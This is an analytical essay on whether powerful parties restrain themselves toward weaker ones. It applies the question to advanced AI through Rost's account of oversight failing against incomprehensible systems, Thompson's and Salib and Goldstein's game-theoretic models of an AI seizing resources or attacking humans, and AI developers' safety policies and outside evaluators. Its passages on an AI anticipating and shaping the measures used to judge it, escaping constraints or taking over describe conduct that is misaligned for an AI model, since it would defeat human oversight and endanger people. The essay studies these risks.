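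In *Theories of Justice* (1989), Brian Barry objects to the idea that justice is a bargain for mutual advantage. If it were, the strong would have no reason to respect its terms once they could do better without them, and the people who need justice most would get the least from it. Barry proposes instead that rules are just if nobody, whatever their bargaining power, could reasonably reject them.

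In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), Martha Nussbaum describes how bargains leave out some people, including those with severe disabilities and those in poor countries, and she extends the argument to animals. She argues that contract theories confuse the question of who designs the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. If only those with something to offer design the rules, the rules tend to serve only them. She includes Rawls in the criticism because he assumes in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people are similar enough in their powers that none can dominate the rest.

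Barry and Nussbaum show that mutual advantage is a poor account of what justice requires, but a defender of Hobbes could accept their moral argument and still expect powerful people to ignore it. However, if people who cannot retaliate do have lasting rights, something other than fear must help sustain those rights.

### Rights for people who could not retaliate

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is one of the best-documented cases of a state protecting people with far less power. Parliament banned British participation in 1807, and the navy then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships. Enslaved people in the colonies could and did revolt, but Africans aboard Brazilian or Spanish ships could not punish Britain for leaving them there.

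In *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. They estimate that it also cost Britain nearly 2% of national income a year for sixty years, much of it through damage to the sugar colonies. Britain had a selfish reason to stop its competitors from using a trade it had given up, but Kaufmann and Pape argue that this and other material interests cannot explain so large a sacrifice.

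They attribute the campaign mainly to religious groups that regarded slavery as a sin for which the nation was responsible. These groups were a minority, but they had some leverage because British governments often had narrow majorities and needed their support. The people they protected had no leverage of their own.

American law on disabled children followed a similar route. In 1970, US schools educated only about one in five children with disabilities, and some states had laws excluding those they considered uneducable. Parents' organisations sued Pennsylvania and won a settlement in 1971. In 1975, Congress passed the Education for All Handicapped Children Act, which gave every disabled child a right to free public education. That right has lasted for half a century under governments of both parties, although Congress has never provided the full share of funding it promised.

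A child with a severe intellectual disability can't threaten a legislature, but the child's parents can vote and go to court. Many other voters know that they could have a disabled child or become disabled themselves, a motive closer to Rawls's veil of ignorance than to mutual restraint. So conviction is one of several explanations for protecting disabled people. In both cases, the people protected did not need power of their own because others with power took up their cause.

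This makes conviction a serious alternative to self-interest as a source of restraint, and in some ways a better protection, since it does not weaken merely because the weaker side has no prospect of governing. But conviction can also favour persecution. Louis XIV seems to have believed sincerely that a kingdom should have one faith, and a more cynical king might have kept his Protestants because they were industrious. Moreover, in both cases, people with humane convictions had influence because politicians needed them. A leader who no longer needs voters, officials or soldiers could ignore both the victims and their sympathisers, unless the leader shared the sympathisers' conviction.

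Rawls's test suggests that a power holder gives better evidence of principle by keeping a burdensome protection while its lead is growing than by keeping it in a close race.

### Governance between very unequal minds

The stronger party so far has been human, and in most recent work on AI and political authority it still is, with AI as its tool. *AI and the Social Contract* (Chung and Schiff, 2025) compares current AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick, and treats AI systems as mediators of political power rather than as parties to the contract. Its examples include immigration screening tools that refused people entry based on opaque risk models and gave them no real chance to contest the decision. These applicants resemble Hume's weak creatures in one respect, since nobody in the system has to feel the effects of their resentment. The officials who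 bought the tool are more powerful than the applicants but no more intelligent.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers an AI system that itself governs people. Rost argues that theories of government rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", a rough parity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Citizens can judge a government's reasons only if they can follow them, and can contest an abuse only if they can recognise it.

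Existing institutions cope with moderate gaps in capability. Most legislators know less about monetary policy than central bankers do, but they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders and replace them. Each of these checks can work without the others, so a secretive central bank may still have to answer to a committee. Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with authority over a limited matter such as verifying a treaty. People have the legal power to override it and must renew its mandate periodically, and the system at least tries to do its job.

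Rost finds that even then the checks fail together, because they all depend on the overseers being able to evaluate what the system does. Legislators cannot tell whether the system's explanation is sound or whether it caused good results, and they cannot be sure that a penalty would work. If three checks each miss one abuse in five and fail independently, all three will miss the same abuse less than 1% of the time. That could rise to 20% if they all rely on the same faulty judgement.

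The power to retaliate, which Hume's condition requires, may not deter abuse if a party cannot tell when the other side has wronged it. For example, people might keep the ability to switch off an AI system but never know when to use it. Rost distinguishes opacity, where better tools could reveal the system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where no human could follow the reasoning even with full access to it. Only incomprehensibility would make oversight permanently impossible, and Rost concedes that the outlook changes a great deal if the problem is opacity.

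Rost also asks what would make such a system accept correction. The historical comparison is the Roman dictator Cincinnatus, who resigned sixteen days after his appointment in 458 BC, once the emergency was over. He lived among people who expected him to step down and could punish him if he refused. A much more capable system would have to want to accept correction or be unable to escape its constraints, and nobody has shown how to guarantee either at that level of capability. Rost leaves open that a system might choose to accept limits because human trust helps it govern well.

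The pessimism is partly a matter of definition, because Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for these checks to work. Whether any real gap will be that wide is an empirical question. Overseers may not need to match a system's reasoning, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and they could use other AI systems to help. Rost, who heads an organisation that studies this kind of governance, replies that a superior system could also anticipate and shape the measures people use to judge it.

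Rost suggests having several AI systems with different objectives check one another, which would restore a kind of parity among the powerful. That parity might not protect people, however. In the junta example, members with strengths 3, 4 and 5 restrain one another but still expel the member with strength 0.1. If people were as weak as that fourth member, a balance among the AI systems would protect them only when at least one system needed them or cared what happened to them.

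## Can a weaker party stay safe because it is useful to the stronger?

A stronger party may protect a weaker one because it profits from the weaker party's work. Gauthier allowed for this when he wrote that parties with complementary abilities can both gain from cooperation. This motive doesn't require the stronger party to fear revenge or expect to lose power, so it could survive even after one side had pulled far ahead in AI, but only if the weaker side still had something to offer.

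Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies the idea to humans and a hypothetical AI system that is far more capable than any of them and gives their welfare no weight. The system's goal is to make paperclips, and it needs zinc, which people own. Thompson then takes away people's defences one at a time.

### From sanctions to payment in advance

At first, people can still punish theft, for example by fining the AI or limiting its electricity. The AI would most like to steal zinc without being punished, but it would rather buy zinc than be punished for stealing it. Punishing the AI also harms the people who do it, so they will do it only if the theft would harm them more. If punishing the AI harms them by 6 units, it can safely steal anything worth less than 6 units to them. Thompson accepts this, since societies put up with some crime too. But many small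 thefts could add up to a large one, so people who saw them coming might be better off punishing the first.

Thompson next considers an AI that is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so the AI has a reason to "skim", or take little enough that they stay. Suppose taking everything yields 10 in the first period and 3 in each later period, because many producers have left, while skimming yields 6 each period. The AI will skim if it values a payoff one period away at 57% or more of the same payoff now. This protection fails if the AI and its rivals agree to be equally greedy.

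People who have nowhere to go may still have the protection that the economist Mancur Olson described. Olson compared a roving bandit, who takes everything and moves on, with a bandit who settles down to rule. The settled bandit collects a share of what people produce for years, so he loses when they produce less. Olson called this stake an "encompassing interest". Thompson's AI faces the same calculation as with skimming, except that its later income falls because people stop producing what they expect to lose. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient, since it has no natural lifespan. It might even bind itself to a fixed tax schedule if people would produce enough extra in return.

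In Thompson's worst case, the AI gets only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. He borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only enough to live on, which leaves almost nothing to steal, and offer to produce more if the AI pays first. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 7. The AI will pay in advance if it values zinc delivered later at least 70% as much as zinc delivered now.

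Payment in advance assumes that the AI can seize goods but can't force anyone to work. Thompson discusses slavery separately and predicts that a patient slave-owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if that raised their output. He also expects self-interest to prevent pointless cruelty, but cruelty can serve a purpose, as when slaveholders in the American South whipped people who picked too little cotton. A different AI might also steal the payment, so something like a vaccine formula would be safer to accept than metal or machinery.

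Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can happen only if people can't impose credible sanctions, they can't leave, and the AI cares too little about the future. But the ability to leave and the AI's concern for the future offer protection only if people produce something the AI wants and can't get more easily without them.

### When people use more than they yield

An invented example shows how that stake can disappear. Suppose a ruler taxes output at a rate t, and people produce less as the rate rises, so that output is 100 × (1 − t). The ruler's income is then

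100 × t × (1 − t).

A 20% tax raises 16 when people produce 80, and an 80% tax also raises 16 because people then produce only 20. The ruler collects the most, 25, at a rate of 50%, which leaves people with 25. Since the ruler then keeps half of any extra output, it will also provide some public goods, such as a road that costs 1 and adds more than 2 to output.

People also use land, water and electricity. If the ruler could get 20 from these resources without the people, it would do better to keep the people. If better machines raised that figure to 30, the ruler would gain 5 in every period by taking the resources. It would then no longer have a stake in the people's survival, even though they would be just as productive as before.

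Once an alternative yields more than the people do, a patient ruler has more reason to remove them than a short-sighted one. Suppose removal brings the ruler a one-time loss of 40 and a gain of 5 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gains are worth 50 in total, so the ruler removes the people. With a factor of 0.8, they are worth only 25, so the ruler leaves the people alone. Thompson's patient superintelligence is therefore safer than a short-sighted one only while people yield more than the alternative.

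A fixed charge could still save them. If the ruler took 35 instead of a share, people would have a reason to produce the full 100. They would keep 65, and the ruler would get more than the 30 it could get without them. But once they had produced 100, the ruler could break its promise and take more. People who expected this would produce less, and the bargain would fail. A court or constitution that could hold the ruler to this promise would make both sides better off in this case. But if the resources would yield more than 100 without people, no payment they could afford would be enough.

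Thompson expects people to remain useful because of comparative advantage. An AI might be better than people at every task and still leave mundane work to them, because its own computing power has more valuable uses. He also considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them but might ruin their environment. Thompson suggests that they could pay it to stop, though it is hard to see what they would pay with.

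### Giving AI systems something to lose

A law professor and a philosopher, Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose that people make themselves useful to AI systems through trade, and do so before the systems become too strong. They are mainly concerned with systems of "moderate power", which could do people terrible harm but would run some risk in a fight. They assume that the systems' goals conflict with ours. Each side can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other. The payoffs are as follows, with the people's first:

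| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| People ignore AI | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that giving AI systems a legal right not to be switched off would solve this. People would gain nothing from it directly and could break their promise as the systems became more capable. A peace treaty would not work either, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which people provide computing time and an AI system designs a vaccine. The system would also need property rights, so that nobody could confiscate what it earned, and the right to sue for damage, because an offer from people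 who were free to destroy it would be closer to a threat.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, each contract is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 contracts both have earned more than the 5,000 they could have got from a surprise attack. This leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just mean that more contracts were necessary. But if the parties are too impatient, no number of contracts is enough. Even an endless series of contracts is worth more than 5,000 only if each side values the next contract at more than 99.94% of the present one. This condition is easier to meet if they trade often. If they trade every day, each side has to value a payoff a year away at about 80% of the same payoff today. If they trade once a month, the figure is over 99%.

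Even patient parties might fight. A side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by trading, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome. Salib and Goldstein expect both sides to trade anyway, because trade is worth so much more. By their numbers, if future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the chance of an attack is below 50%. If trade is worth 10,000, that limit rises to 83%. They recommend granting the rights early, while people can still control AI systems and could make them work without pay. An AI system would then have better evidence that people meant to cooperate.

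The argument that usefulness protects the weaker party draws on evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups had similar abilities, so we can't learn much from either result about trade with a far more capable partner.

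### Would trade outlast parity?

Salib and Goldstein think people will stay better than AI at some tasks for longer than many expect, perhaps including delicate manual work. For the period after that, their argument relies on comparative advantage. They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour, faster than her accountant. She still pays the accountant $300 because half an hour of her own time is worth $500.

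An AI system whose goal was to discover prime numbers might hire people to maintain its servers for the same reason. Controlling the repair robots itself would use chips that could otherwise search for primes. The better it became at finding primes, the more primes it would give up by diverting those chips, so greater ability could make people more useful to it.

This depends on what the system is short of. People can live without AI chips, but they need energy. If energy limits the system, Salib and Goldstein concede that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. As with the ruler in the tax example, people are safe only while their work is worth more than what they use. Salib and Goldstein also accept that trade wouldn't protect people from a system that could defeat them with almost no loss to itself or had no use for any human work.

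Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living wage. The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which lost most of their jobs to engines. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. A horse could still pull a plough, but keeping it was no longer worth the expense. Unlike horses, people can own land and make contracts, but this helps them only if the AI respects property and contracts. Companies obey courts today partly because the state is stronger than they are. A system that no court could punish would keep its contracts only for the sake of future trade, so contract law would add little protection when people most needed it.

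The proposed rights could even help an AI system reach that point, because it could spend its earnings on weapons or improving itself. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. They might have to report how they used their computing power, and they would have no right to copy themselves freely. Salib and Goldstein also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, so that an AI would gain less from defeating people. This might deter an attack, or it might give the stronger side a reason to attack, as the Huguenots' strongholds did.

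### Governments that no longer need taxpayers

Citizens' safety may also depend on their usefulness. Modern governments need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Educated people who can speak and move freely tend to produce more, so even a selfish government has some reason to provide schools and respect certain freedoms. According to the "intelligence curse" argument, advanced AI would remove this reason, because companies and governments would get their income from machines and gain little by investing in people.

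Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a related argument that people could lose control without anyone staging a coup or even wanting this to happen. They call this "gradual disempowerment". As Irwin, Wu and Barez summarise it in *Position* (2026), AI displaces people from nearly all economic and social functions, and governments respond less to citizens whose support they no longer need.

People could lose their influence long before anyone gained by removing them. Suppose the government in the tax example still collects 25 from its people but now gets another 75 from AI companies. It still wants the 25, so it has a reason to keep people productive. But a general strike would once have cost it all its revenue and now costs it a quarter. The government can therefore refuse the strikers' demands, and it has more money to spend on policing them.

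Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models, and want governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to help citizens. The tax could replace some of the revenue lost when people stop working, but it would also make the government depend on AI for revenue, which is the source of the problem. Irwin and colleagues would charge only final consumers, so the government would at least want people to have money to spend. That incentive is weak if the money comes from the government, because with a 10% surcharge, giving people 100 to spend on AI services would bring back only about 9 in tax.

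### How good is the comparison with oil states?

Irwin and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which live mainly on income from natural resources. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after adjusting for income. He suggested that oil lets governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

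*Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) disagreed. It followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not make them more authoritarian. Many oil states may have been autocratic for reasons that predate oil. *The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalyzed the same data and found that oil began to hold back democracy around the end of the 1970s, after governments had taken control of oil income from foreign companies. If Andersen and Ross are right, the effect depends on who collects the money. An AI boom whose profits stayed with private companies might not free governments from relying on taxpayers, although the companies would still need fewer workers.

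*Natural Resource Rents, Local Taxes, and Government Performance* (Martínez 2023) tests the importance of taxes more directly by comparing local governments in Colombia. Extra tax revenue improved public services more than extra oil royalties did. This supports the intelligence curse argument, but only for the quality of local services. It doesn't show that officials with oil money start to violate people's rights.

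The Gulf monarchies fit the theory less well. Qatar's government doesn't tax its citizens' salaries and needs little of their work. It gives them few political rights, but it still provides free education and healthcare. Foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but have much weaker legal protection than citizens. Their usefulness has not made them secure, largely because employers can replace them with other foreigners. If millions of copies of an AI system could do a person's job, that person would be even easier to replace.

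Rulers may also spend money on citizens because they fear a revolt. In early 2011, as uprisings spread across the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending, including on housing and public-sector jobs. The government needed to prevent a revolt, even though it didn't need its citizens' taxes. A government with a loyal automated police force would have less reason to spend this money.

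Norway is the usual counterexample. It was already an established democracy when companies found a large oil field there in 1969, and its voters have kept control of the oil income since. But Norwegians went on working and paying taxes, so their government continued to depend heavily on them.

Oil states are a milder test than a highly automated state would be, for two reasons. They still rely on human soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. An oil field also uses little that citizens need, so a ruler has no reason to take most of their land or electricity to pump more oil, whereas data centres compete with households for electricity. Evidence from oil states can therefore help show whether governments become less accountable when they don't need taxes, but not what they would do if they also didn't need soldiers, or if they wanted the resources that keep people alive.

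### People who can still vote

In a democracy, people who lose their jobs keep their votes. Retired people produce little for the market, yet rich democracies spend on average about 8% of national income on public pensions. Retirees vote in large numbers, and workers support pensions partly because they expect to be old themselves. People who lost their jobs to AI would also have votes, so politicians would have a reason to support them as long as they had to win elections. But the owners of AI companies don't need to expect to become unemployed, so they might not support payments to the unemployed the way workers support pensions.

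The 2026 essay *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that displaced workers could use their votes to force a settlement. OpenAI has suggested a 32-hour working week and a public wealth fund, but the essay treats such plans as an opening offer in a negotiation that hasn't started. It predicts a populist backlash in the US if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and people clearly blame AI. Recent estimates suggest that each extra point of unemployment takes about one point from the governing party's share of the presidential vote. Donald Trump would have lost the 2024 election if his share had been two points lower.

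The essay admits that the two-point threshold is speculative and that mass unemployment may never arrive. In its historical examples, people could withhold work or military service as well as votes. Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal developed under pressure from strikers who occupied factories, and Britain built its welfare state after a war that had required the whole population's help. Voters whom AI had made unnecessary as workers and soldiers would have only the vote, and would depend on the government to hold the election and accept the result. They would have more leverage if they reached a settlement while employers and armies still needed them.

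## Do AI developers keep limits on themselves when rivals may overtake them?

An AI developer that leads today may trail within weeks, which seems a good reason to want limits on whoever leads. However, a developer's limits on itself would not protect it from a rival that overtakes it, because the rival would not be bound by them. A new government inherits the old one's courts and AI agents, whereas if OpenAI overtook Anthropic, it would bring its own models and rules.

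Under the payoffs in the earlier two-party example, a developer would favour a law that binds every developer if its own chance of leading were below 70%. If it limits only itself, it still gives up 3 when it leads but saves nothing when it trails, unless its example persuades others to hold back too. If developers act from self-interest, those who may be overtaken will therefore abandon limits that bind only themselves and ask for laws that bind everyone.

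### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Since September 2023, Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for preventing catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, so the company would have to delay a model whose safeguards weren't ready.

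Anthropic gave up that commitment on February 24, 2026, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It blamed "a collective action problem": if one developer paused and the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

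The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company writes of its industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." For example, it recommends that any developer whose AI can automate research should make a strong case that even a top-tier state could not cause a catastrophe by stealing the model. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security projects, log all critical development work and publish the results. Anthropic does not guarantee that this will meet the standard it recommends.

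Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will rely on its own judgement that the benefits exceed the risks. He also credits the company for admitting this openly rather than quietly breaking the old promise later.

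We would expect a self-interested company to make this change, but Anthropic says it did so because the world could be less safe if it paused alone. That may be true, but a company that mainly wanted to keep its customers could make the same argument, so the text alone cannot show which motive led to the change.

### Limits that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy lists situations in which Anthropic does promise to act. The first two concern "highly capable" models. In the July version, these are models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive price, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

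| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better precaution that Anthropic could adopt as cheaply | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
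| A close race with at least one careless competitor | No specific delay |

The last row is an inference from what the appendix leaves out, and it may be the most likely situation.

In the first row, Anthropic promises the most restraint when it is furthest ahead, which is the opposite of what Gauthier and Buchanan would lead us to expect. This makes sense for preventing accidents, because a company with a year's lead can spend six months on safety and still be ahead. But a long lead also makes it easier to dominate everyone else, and the promise covers only catastrophic risk from the models. A long lead could therefore make a developer more careful about accidents but less restrained in how it uses its power.

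The second row is hard to satisfy because it requires evidence about every relevant competitor. If there are four, and each independently has an 80% chance of being careful enough, there is only a 41% chance that all four will be. Also, if every developer adopted the same rule, each might stay careless for lack of proof that the others were careful, even though each would be careful if the others were. Anthropic hopes developers can avoid this by making their precautions visible.

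OpenAI added a similar clause to its own safety framework in April 2025. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time.

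The check on overall risk weakens as more companies rely on it. Suppose the first careless release creates a 10% risk of disaster and each later one adds half a percentage point. No single addition looks important, but ten of them raise the risk to 15%. Anthropic's policy allows the same kind of reasoning, but any risk report that depends heavily on it needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets company leaders approve or reject safety recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions.

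A clause that lets an AI developer match a competitor's weaker safeguards does little to punish that competitor, though it may look like mutual restraint. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards because a competitor did, most of the added risk falls on the public. The competitor loses little, so it had little reason to be more careful.

### Slowing down anyway

Anthropic has since narrowed the gap in its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company writes that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover. It described the change as mostly a clarification.

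On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work, and the company had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay may be extended if he isn't satisfied in January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

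The six-week delay could matter because it is nearly as long as the median lead at the top of Epoch AI's index. It would matter more if Anthropic were also holding back finished products. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, whereas Mathur describes a later start to training, which does not take any current products off the market.

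No line in the appendix clearly required the delay, since Amodei says the leading US companies are only a few months apart. The delay is therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than any clause. But part of the work protects Anthropic's own property, because one aim is to make the model weights (the numbers that determine how a model operates) harder to steal. The company had also just sold shares to the public. HuffPost Greece, citing the Financial Times, reported that its share price was up 8%, but one day's price isn't enough to show whether investors liked the delay.

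Anthropic also activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy shortly before its stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report cited in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). So the policy still affects what the company does, even without the old promise to pause.

### Outside evaluators

Some of the pressure for restraint came from employees. The letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, two months before Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Researchers had also left Anthropic and warned publicly about the technology, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. A developer has to listen to such people while it can't easily replace them. They may lose that leverage, since Anthropic reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work.

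In the essay, Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, with the kind of access employees have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly promised the same. On September 29, Anthropic, OpenAI and several competitors signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

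| Promise | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with employee-like access | A team from the nonprofit METR had begun to receive it, and Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture |
| OpenAI: the same | OpenAI had agreed pilots with four organisations, on narrower terms |
| The accord: an outside auditor or evaluator | Both companies had appointed some, but no law enforced the promise |

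Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep more control over evaluators than their public promises suggested. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as October 5. Three days later, Anthropic seemed to have shifted its position. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI denied wanting approval over whole reports and said that it redacts confidential information.

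METR's formal position as an evaluator of Anthropic looks fairly strong. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments and that evaluators should not own shares in a company they evaluate. Anthropic had already limited its own choice of reviewers in April, when it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve those who examine its risk reports. In July, however, it narrowed its commitment to share the unredacted reports internally, from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees.

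OpenAI's arrangements, announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, have tighter limits. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside the company for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and a team from Transluce will have six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

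Apollo may publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In October it had dismissed three employees for mishandling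 sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He points out that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the September pledge. This resembles Dixit and colleagues' finding that a legal limit can reduce voluntary compromise. The accord gave OpenAI an easier standard to meet, although OpenAI might have failed to meet the harder one anyway.

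Anthropic's promise prompted a matching one from OpenAI within days, so competition can sometimes encourage restraint. But inviting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing, and OpenAI had other reasons to do it. California sued the company that same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

Evaluators could still make firmer promises possible. Anthropic will match its competitors' caution only if it has strong evidence of that caution, and METR now works with both companies. METR's public reports on each could supply some of that evidence, if they aren't too heavily redacted. The reports' value also depends on whether anyone acts on them. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings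 have little influence on development decisions.

### Who limits the company itself?

Apollo will test whether OpenAI's training rewards models for subverting control, whether models subvert control in evaluations or inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A model that faithfully helped OpenAI's leaders seize power could pass all of these tests.

Even a selfish company that expects to lead forever has a reason to prevent accidents, such as its model escaping control or helping a terrorist, because these are likely to harm the company too. But it could profit from abuses of power, such as using its model to spy on competitors or regulators. The insurance motive therefore matters mainly for abuses of power, and developers' safety frameworks contain much less about these than about accidents.

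Anthropic's policy recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict insiders who might get around the rules on how models may be used, "up to and including the company’s CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. The company does plan to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by insiders and for training that departs from its published constitution for Claude. That could expose an executive who was secretly training a model to be loyal to them, unless the executive also controlled the logs.

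In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether people are gaining power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Helping a group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society is one of the few things Claude must never do, whatever the argument for it.

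The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec address limits on the company mostly through promises about how its models will be used. OpenAI writes that humanity should control how AI is used, and that it will not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic processes. Customers cannot override the document's highest rules, but OpenAI can because it writes them.

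Anthropic can likewise rewrite Claude's constitution without anyone else's consent. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so the company could also train a specialised model on other principles without amending it. Under the constitution, Claude may refuse a task but should not use deception or sabotage to resist correction or retraining. Like the technical locks discussed earlier, the rule against helping Anthropic seize power is therefore a much weaker restraint on an executive who can have Claude retrained than on one who can only give it orders.

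The rule therefore mainly protects against a rogue employee, or against leaders who would need many colleagues' help to change the training. It could also protect Anthropic's present leaders if someone ousted them and tried to use Claude immediately. It does not protect them against OpenAI or Google, whose models would not follow it.

### Why ask for a law?

Only a rule that applies to every developer would still protect a company after a competitor overtook it. Anthropic backed three such transparency measures, according to The Decoder: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and sets a 72-hour deadline for incident reports.

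The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission can demand information about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model itself and order its maker to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the maker up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can't get out of these rules by publishing a new policy, which is how Anthropic got out of its pledge to pause.

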